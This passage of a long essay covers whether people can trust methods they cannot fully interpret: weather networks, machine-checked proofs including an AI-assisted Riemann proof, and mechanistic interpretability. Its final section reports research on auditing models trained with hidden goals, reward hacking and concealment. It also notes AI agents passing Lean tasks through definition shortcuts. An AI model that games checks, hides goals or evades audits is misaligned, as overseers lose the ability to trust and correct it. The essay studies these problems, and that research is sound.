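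Scorzato agrees that test results are not enough, but he also wants a model people can interpret, because he thinks the assumptions in a large network are too complex to judge. He separates two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from errors whose pattern is known, such as chance in which patients were tested, and standard methods can measure it. All other uncertainty is systematic, including that from a distorted sample or a wrong model, and nobody can estimate it without further assumptions. In the pneumonia records, a larger sample would have reduced the statistical uncertainty but not the systematic uncertainty from the effect of intensive care.

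A network's own confidence cannot replace those assumptions. Scorzato cites evidence that the usual measure of confidence tends to overestimate the network's accuracy by more as inputs get further from the training data.

The pneumonia rule fits Sullivan's account well, because it was extremely transparent and still misleading until doctors supplied the missing fact about treatment. The storm experiment also supports her account, because Sun and colleagues found a limit of FourCastNet without working out how its weights produce a forecast. But they had to know enough about storms to decide what to delete, and the average scores gave no sign of the limit, as Scorzato would have predicted. His case for requiring an interpretable model is weaker. A readable model makes a doubtful assumption easier to find, but people can also find one by studying where the data came from or by retraining the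 model without some of it.

Sullivan was writing about scientific understanding rather than safety, and someone deciding whether to approve a network needs more evidence than she asks for. A hospital can have good evidence that moles and cancer are connected and still not know how the network will perform with a different camera.

### Fitted approximations in physics models

Explicit models can fail outside their range too. Scorzato's own example is Newton's laws, which passed every test for more than two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they don't hold. Although the laws are about as simple and readable as a theory can be, nobody could have found their limit by reading them.

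A physics-based weather model with 9 km grid boxes cannot calculate most clouds from the basic equations, because they are smaller than a box. Developers use simplified formulas for the combined effect of clouds, turbulence and other small-scale processes, and adjust some of the numbers in them until the results match observations. These formulas are therefore also fitted to the past, and they may be wrong in a warmer climate.

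Forecasts of temperature near the ground depend heavily on these approximations, and physics models are known to have trouble with the still, cold layer of air that forms there at night. Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, using a few numbers for each place estimated from forecasts for 2018 and 2019. The share of 2022 heat records that exceeded every forecast in the ensemble fell from 39–45% to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. Although the ensemble was built on the laws of motion, it took a correction learned from data to remove most of this error. However, the corrected ensemble forecast records too often.

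People don't always understand physics models well, either. Doboszewski and Elder quote the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who argues that climate modellers do not always know which features of a model explain its successes and failures. The equations are explicit, but they don't show how thousands of approximations behave when they interact.

Physics models still have one advantage in unprecedented weather. Air obeys the same laws of motion at 45°C as at 35°C, so a forecaster has reason to expect a model's main equations to hold in a storm stronger than any before it, even if the approximations for clouds do not. There is no comparable reason to expect FourCastNet to remain accurate in such a storm, and Sun and colleagues' experiment is a reason to expect that it won't.

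### Reasons to expect a pattern to continue

Before relying on a method in new conditions, people need a reason to think that whatever made it work will still be there. The reason may be a law of physics, or evidence that the new case resembles old ones in the ways that matter, and it need not fully explain the method. Doctors did not have to understand the pneumonia network's weights to know that its low risk scores for patients with asthma depended on intensive care, or that its users planned to withdraw that care.

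Developers can look for such reasons by asking how people produced the training data and whether using the model will change those habits. They can also copy Sun and colleagues by withholding the most extreme cases from training and testing on them afterwards. This takes a lot of computing power, since each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four specialised processors, even though FourCastNet is small by current standards. It also works only for conditions that someone has thought of, such as hurricanes or construction zones.

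For hazards of that kind, a second method with different weaknesses offers some protection. Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep running physics-based and learned models in parallel. When the two forecasts of a storm differ, forecasters know to be careful. Adding another learned model would help much less, since the three that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to make mistakes on the same records, perhaps because all were trained on ERA5.

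## Mathematical proofs that machines can check and people cannot follow

A mathematical proof covers every case its statement mentions, so it does not depend on new cases resembling old ones. Until the 1970s, a mathematician who accepted a proof could usually follow it or knew somebody who could. It therefore hardly mattered whether rigour came from checking a proof's steps or from understanding the proof. Since then, mathematicians have had to decide how to regard proofs that only a computer has checked in full.

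### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions never match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest possible regions. They listed fewer than 2,000 small arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that any map containing one of these arrangements can be shrunk, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map can be turned into one for the original. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because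 the original was the smallest map without one. The original therefore has one too, which contradicts the assumption, so no map needs five colours.

Appel and Haken did the first part of this argument largely by hand, over hundreds of pages, and the second part took about 1,200 hours of computer time. For an arrangement surrounded by a ring of 14 regions, the program had to deal with all 199,291 essentially different colourings of the ring.

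The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the proof of the four-colour theorem was not surveyable, meaning that no mathematician could go through it all. People believed the part done by computer because a machine had run and given the expected answer, which he considered a kind of experiment. He did not reject the theorem, but argued that anyone who accepts it has changed the meaning of "proof". Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this is not what makes it a proof.

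Later events favoured Teller. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the part that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. In the 1990s four other mathematicians gave up trying to check the original and wrote a simpler computer proof with 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which the proof checker Coq verified every step, including those previously done by hand. This left little room to doubt the theorem but did not make it much easier to understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* describes interviews in which the mathematician Terence Tao says there is still no conceptually clear proof.

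### The argument of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* in 1979, when Dijkstra and others were urging programmers to prove their programs correct. They argued that these advocates had misunderstood why people believe mathematics. A published proof leaves out most of the steps of a full logical deduction, and they wrote that for almost all theorems "no such deduction ever took place or ever will" (quoted in Bernstein, *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, 2025).

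In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people work with it. Its author explains it to a colleague, a referee reads it, and others restate it, generalise it and use it in their own proofs. If it is wrong, somebody is likely to run into a contradiction. In one of their examples, American and Japanese topologists claimed to have proved incompatible results. The two groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion turned against the Japanese result only when a third group found a new proof that supported the American one.

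De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs could never go through this process. Such proofs are long and dull, so nobody would read one for pleasure or explain it to a friend. Each is also about one particular program, so nobody would use it to prove something else, and a programmer who changed the program would have to start the proof again.

Machine-checkable proofs are tedious, as their critics said, but a computer can check them without losing concentration. CompCert, a verified compiler, has since shown that a proof few people will ever read can make a program more dependable. Bernstein uses case studies to argue that it is now often practical to include computer-checked proofs in mathematical papers too.

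### Fetzer and the VIPER lawsuit

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He thought the social process was irrelevant, because even a perfect proof about a program concerns an abstract machine that follows its rules by definition. People can find out only by observation whether a physical computer follows those rules. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to condemn the article as irresponsible and dangerous, and complained that it attacked a claim no serious researcher made.

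In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor provided a practical example of Fetzer's distinction. Users learned that it gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a table built into the chip had missing entries. Even a program proved correct would have given the same wrong answers if it relied on those divisions. Chip makers responded by using more formal verification, which can find such mistakes in a design but cannot show that each manufactured chip matches the design.

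By then a dispute about the word "proved" had reached the courts. In the 1980s a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses where failure could kill people. Its engineers described the chip at several levels, from what each instruction should do down to the individual circuits. Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, used a proof checker to show that the top two descriptions agreed, and proved part of the link to the third. The designers relied on extensive simulation for the lowest level. Publicity for VIPER nevertheless described its design as proven correct.

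Cohn herself warned in 1989 that a proof can relate one description of a chip to another, but not to the physical chip. In 1991 Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought the right to sell VIPER, sued the ministry for misrepresenting what the proof showed. The ministry contested the claim, and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no judge had to decide what counts as a proof. Sociologists including Donald MacKenzie had predicted a few years earlier that a court would one day face this question.

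Fetzer's objection would have applied even if every link between the descriptions had been proved. The dispute over VIPER had a more ordinary cause, which was that buyers who read "proven correct" could not tell which links had been proved and which had been checked by simulation. The same difficulty still arises. In October 2025 the company Succinct Labs announced work to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces evidence that a computation ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) later reported that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

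### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread roughly as evenly as they can be.

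Computers have confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function, but mathematicians do not count that as proof, because numerical evidence about primes has misled them before. A standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below x gives too high a figure for every large x that anyone has tried. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate must sometimes be too low, and this probably first happens near a number with 317 digits.

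Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, from 6 October to 16 November 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). On 20 November he released a proof, together with a more general result about related functions. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at ten seconds a line, without sleeping, would take five and a half years. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

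The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

### What the kernel checks

As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, Lean turns the instructions that a user writes into a single program called a proof term. A small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, then checks this term. For example, suppose there are already proofs of two facts:

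h₁ : a ≤ b

h₂ : b ≤ c

Mathlib, a library of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, has a rule called le_trans. If h₁ is a proof that a ≤ b and h₂ is a proof that b ≤ c, then the term "le_trans h₁ h₂" is a proof that a ≤ c. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, confirms that h₁ ends with the same number that h₂ starts with. It would reject the term if h₂ were a proof that d ≤ c. This check doesn't require any understanding of what the numbers mean, and checking a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would consist of an enormous number of checks like it.

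The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. DeMillo and Lipton report in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that AI tools found several in the summer of 2026. Lean accepted false proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. A separately written checker, nanoda, accepted them too because its design had the same weaknesses. Butler and Finelli described the same problem in flight software, where separately written versions may fail in the same places.

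The people who checked Alpöge's proof therefore used more than a second copy of Lean. Mint reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an export of the proof that contained no code to run, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere. In checks by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

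Tymoczko's description still fits, because people rely on a report of what a machine did. Fetzer could add that the proofs about con-leche and con-ron do not cover the chips they run on. But within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof without errors, and it is very unlikely that random faults in different computers would all hide the same mistake.

### What people still had to read

A checker can establish that a proof reaches its conclusion, but somebody has to make sure that this conclusion is the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of it in Mathlib more than a year before the proof. In words, it is:

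Every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, other than 1 and the negative even integers, has real part 1/2.

The last exclusion is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has none at 1, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one, and the statement leaves that point out. A reader has to notice details like this and decide that they do no harm. The reader must also follow Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but all of this means reading pages rather than millions of lines.

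The checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement, not an easier one. They also listed the axioms, the facts that a proof takes for granted. The proof used only the three found in ordinary Lean proofs, and none was a restatement of the hypothesis. Sutherland also used the result to prove other statements that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A mistake in Mathlib's definition would probably have shown up in those proofs.

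This statement was unusually easy to check because it was short and experts had written it before there was a proof to fit it to. Kallel (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that one AI laboratory had released with Lean proofs in August 2026. People had to read only the statements, and the proofs were about 380 times as long. But those statements contained 218 new definitions, and an error in any of them could make a theorem mean something else. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of AI agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

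### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a shorter version of the proof on 25 November, five days after the release. He, his colleagues and Claude had cut it to 76,000 lines. The shorter version contains the same five main results and passed independent checks. At ten seconds a line, someone could read it in about five working weeks.

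Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and 17 million lines was a poor measure of how hard the theorem is. The same applies to the widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a version in ordinary language, which Alpöge meant as a joke. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* had argued that shortening a proof requires understanding it. Yet Claude and a few people shortened this one by 99.6% within days, before any mathematician had published a full account of how it works, and the checkers could confirm that the result was still a proof.

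A shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. Sernau's group also released a version meant to be more readable, which has roughly 300,000 lines, about four times as many as the short one.

Others have tried to explain the ideas. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, set out the main argument in 15 steps. Two other accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI wrote much of them and no one has fully reviewed them. On 2 December Olga Holtz, of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*.

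MeteoWeb describes how it works. Holtz defines a certain weighted sum over primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). A zero in the wrong place would make the sum exceed a particular limit, so if the sum stays below that limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true. A mathematician can follow this argument in an afternoon, but readers still have to go to the Lean proof for the hardest part, proving that the sum stays below the limit.

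Readers also have to be careful about what a Lean proof certifies, because it may not follow the argument it was meant to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty argument into Lean. The argument reached a true conclusion, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression is 1 and this product is −1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have thought that the original argument was sound.

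Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious mismatches between the written paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The paper states a stronger version of one estimate than the code establishes. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the theorem itself is secure. But human reviewers still need to check the written explanation, as well as the long accounts of the Riemann proof.

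### Thurston and the goal of understanding

The Fields medallist William Thurston had explained in 1994 why such a proof would leave people dissatisfied. He thought that few people who complained about the four-colour proof doubted the theorem, and that they wanted to understand it as well as know that it was true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, which he thought a better question than how they prove theorems. Collas (2026) uses the same question to discuss AI in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

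In the 1970s Thurston proved a series of important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers were terse, and other mathematicians soon began leaving the subject because they thought he would finish it before they could contribute. He concluded that he had given them results when they also wanted his ways of thinking. When he moved to another subject, he spent much more time explaining the background, and many people joined him.

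In June 2026, five months before the Riemann proof, a group of mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which calls for action on the challenges AI poses for mathematical research. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explains why he co-authored the declaration and describes expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze, quoted in *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an article from the IMA, a British mathematical society, welcomed the declaration and also called human understanding the goal of research. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress towards that goal, because a person usually had to develop new ideas and then explain them to convince anyone else.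 Once a company can get a certified answer without the explanation, a solution need not add to human understanding.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University on the Riemann proof. He said that the question in mathematics is why something is true, and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all." Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was more hopeful and said the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it.

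In an interview described by HeadTopics and recorded before the proof appeared, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says that people might not understand a proof either because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated for anyone to absorb in a lifetime. The work since 20 November suggests that poor explanation was a large part of the problem with this proof. Complexity may be more of the problem with the four-colour theorem, since after 50 years its known proofs still depend on a computer working through hundreds of cases.

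### What remains of the 1979 argument

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described fairly accurately how mathematicians of their time came to trust theorems, but their claim that people could not reasonably trust a long, tedious proof without that process has not held up. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months before Alpöge's release. The draft was unfinished, so the comparison is not quite fair, but after months human readers had not settled whether it was right, whereas the checkers settled that question for Alpöge's much longer proof in a day.

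People still took part by writing and reviewing Mathlib's definitions, building competing checkers, attacking those checkers to find bugs, and rerunning one another's tests. A mathematician who accepts the result relies on that community, even if nobody in it has read the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still applies something like the older standard. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance over at least two years.

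DeMillo and Lipton restated their argument in November 2026, after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers. They accept that a checker can confirm a proof's logic, but they argue that a proof nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all." They regard the checker's confirmation as almost worthless because such a proof conveys only a single bit of information.

Knowing only that a theorem is true can be very useful. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its answers were guaranteed only if a general form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Testing a number n then requires only a simple calculation with each whole number up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 for a 100-digit number. Alpöge's result covers the general form that Miller's test needs, so a programmer can rely on the test without knowing anything about the proof. The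 same goes for many other results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis.

Their stronger point is that mathematicians also reuse the ideas inside a proof, which they can't do until someone has extracted them. Even this kind of reuse has begun. Root.cz reports that on 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, although that work takes three outside results as axioms.

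Every step of Alpöge's Riemann proof is explicit, and a checker gives the same verdict on it every time, yet nobody understood the whole proof when the Lean community certified it. Mathematicians were still right to accept it. A person can therefore rely on a method without understanding why it works, provided that a trustworthy checker has confirmed every step towards a precise conclusion.

This supports requiring checkable steps more than it supports judging by performance, since trillions of successful tests had not settled the question. But it does not show that checking a neural network's steps would be enough, because the steps in a Lean proof establish a conclusion about every case, while the multiplications in ARC's 432-weight network produce only a single answer.

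## What reading an AI model's internals adds to testing it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the parts and computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour, and try to describe in ordinary words what each one does. If they succeeded completely, an engineer could inspect a network much as a programmer inspects code. So far they have explained only fragments of large models, and experts disagree about how much weight to give these partial explanations relative to test results.

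### Features, circuits, probes and steering

When a network processes an input, each neuron (one of its small internal units) produces a number called its activation. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a short history of attempts to interpret these numbers. Researchers found some neurons with an obvious meaning in early image models. One responded to cars, partly by combining signals from neurons that responded to wheels.

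In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores concepts as combinations of neurons because combinations far outnumber neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A layer with 512 neurons has 130,816 such pairs.

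A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these combinations. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across many neurons, which researchers call a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training pushes almost every f to zero, so only a few features are active for any one input, and people can often name them. Anthropic found one feature that represents genres of music that express discontent.

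A circuit is a group of features that activate one another. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates an "Austin" feature.

Researchers can also use two simpler tools. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

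Researchers set a probe's weights using labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, so that a high score indicates dishonesty. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers might subtract the average activations for dishonest answers from those for honest ones, and add the difference to the model's activations as it produces each new answer. Anthropic once steered a model by strengthening its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Probes and steering can both work even when nobody can explain the rest of the network.

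### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

Amodei's main argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model would give reassuring answers in a test, so good answers are poor evidence that it is honest. He compares such a test to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to scan a model for a tendency to lie or seek power, as doctors use MRI to look for disease. The researchers could then correct any problem with more training and scan the model again.

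He thinks reading a model's internals could also help developers block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Developers now discover jailbreaks only when somebody tries them. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model has and how a prompt releases it, they might block whole classes at once.

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei was more cautious about a true MRI for AI, expecting it within five to ten years. Researchers had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

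Amodei is right that tests alone can't rule out deception, but it doesn't follow that a scan of the model's internals would be any more reliable.

### Complex systems and short explanations

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the next month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard large networks as complex systems, in which a huge number of parts affect one another weakly and nobody can trace the whole system's behaviour to a few of them. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another.

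The critics' best argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of what a large model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, and a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is roughly a billionth of the size. If a paragraph captured everything the model did, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. The explanation will leave out the unusual cases that fit no simple rule, and those are often the cases in which a system does harm.

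Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. In 2021 researchers described a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in a different collection of texts it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that carried out one task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance.

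The argument about length is a good reason to doubt that anyone will understand a whole model from a summary, but it has less force against narrow explanations. An auditor who wants to know whether a model secretly favours one country doesn't need an account of how it writes poetry. A test score is also a very short description of a model, and it leaves out rare cases too. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into boxes of air and calculate what happens in each one, so a complex system can be usefully broken into parts at the right scale.

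Hendrycks and Hiscott partly agree. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to make models more honest or harder to attack. But they object to starting from the smallest parts, an approach they think appeals mainly to researchers with "neat" tastes, and they cite Breiman on the power of methods that nobody can interpret.

### An isolated demand for rigour

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards for advanced AI. He explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). He thinks people who argue as Amodei does make an "isolated demand for rigor", applying a strict standard to only one side. They point out that a deceptive model could pass behavioural tests, but assume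 that evidence from inside the model has no equally serious flaws.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to read a model's internals, reproduce its activations only approximately, and some of what they leave out might matter. Researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily tell whether there is none or their tools missed it. So Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never show their absence also applies to interpretability.

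Nanda doubts that either kind of evidence will give high reliability against an AI system much more intelligent than people. He recommends combining imperfect methods that fail for different reasons. Besides looking inside a model, developers can read the reasoning it writes before answering, ask many copies the same question and look for inconsistencies, or set up situations that tempt it to misbehave. As with separately written flight software, developers cannot assume that these methods fail independently.

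His team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by reducing their error in reproducing activations, but couldn't say what a lower error would allow anyone to do. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team later gave up the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks and decided to judge its work by tasks with a measurable result, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It tries the simplest method first and uses a more complicated one only if that fails. The team now holds explanations to the standard that Breiman's algorithmic culture applied to models, by requiring them to make predictions that someone can check.

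### Detecting harmful requests

An experiment that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in March 2025 helped to change the team's direction. It compared how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes could detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them.

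The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on similar examples and on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected the autoencoder to do better on this new data, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that can use every activation.

They measured the probability that a detector scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the similar examples and more than 0.999 on the new ones. Detectors that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. Those that used about 20 features did very well on similar data but noticeably worse on new data, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. When they gave a linear probe the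 autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score on new data fell by about 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some relevant information.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a mistake in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two collections, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, since otherwise the linear probe would probably have learned to treat questions as harmless. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to find similar flaws in data, and autoencoders rarely beat simple probes in their tests either.

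The experiment counts against one tool but not against looking inside models, since the winning probe also reads activations. The probe doesn't explain those activations, though, and nobody has to know what its weights mean to use it. Like the model, it is a black box, so people have to judge it by its measured reliability.

### Searching for a hidden flaw

Researchers can train a probe for harmful requests because they know what they are looking for, but an auditor who suspects a model has a hidden goal may not know what that goal is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find one anyway. They trained a model to exploit the known mistakes of the automatic programs that score answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that these programs overrate recipes with chocolate. They then asked four teams that knew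 nothing about this to find what was wrong with the model.

The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and some of them made good use of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Amodei cites the exercise as practical experience in using interpretability to find flaws. But the exercise covered only one model, and the successful teams could also search the training data, which included descriptions of the mistakes. The exercise is good evidence that auditors benefit from more access, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from reading the model's internals.

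In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

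An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always talk to the model. At the end of each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that make the model continue a raw text | 58.0% |
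| Many prompts that make it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the first words of the reply supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods, in which a second AI model writes a wide variety of prompts. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

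This is the best quantitative evidence on the question so far, and it favours black-box methods. But the investigator was a fairly small AI model that often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence a tool had given it. Human experts might do better with the same evidence. The most successful black-box tools also require more access than an ordinary chat window provides, which may help explain why Anthropic's fourth team did badly.

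The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Having the model continue raw text exposed more than 80% of the behaviours taught through documents, but the black-box tools lost most of their advantage on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, resembles one that develops a hidden goal by accident.

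### Neurons that people can read

In the autumn of 2026, new results made a full decomposition look less hopeless. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to publicise a famous example of an unreadable neuron, which responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers had misunderstood the neuron, and that it detects V shapes and also responds to foxes' faces and pointed flames. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

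Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023. With newer AI tools, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

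Other researchers have found similar signs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested short descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons would fire.

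*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron fires for two subjects with little in common, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

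Nanda was less impressed than many others. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling Cammarata's result "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. He also points out that harmless-looking neurons may be harmful in combination.

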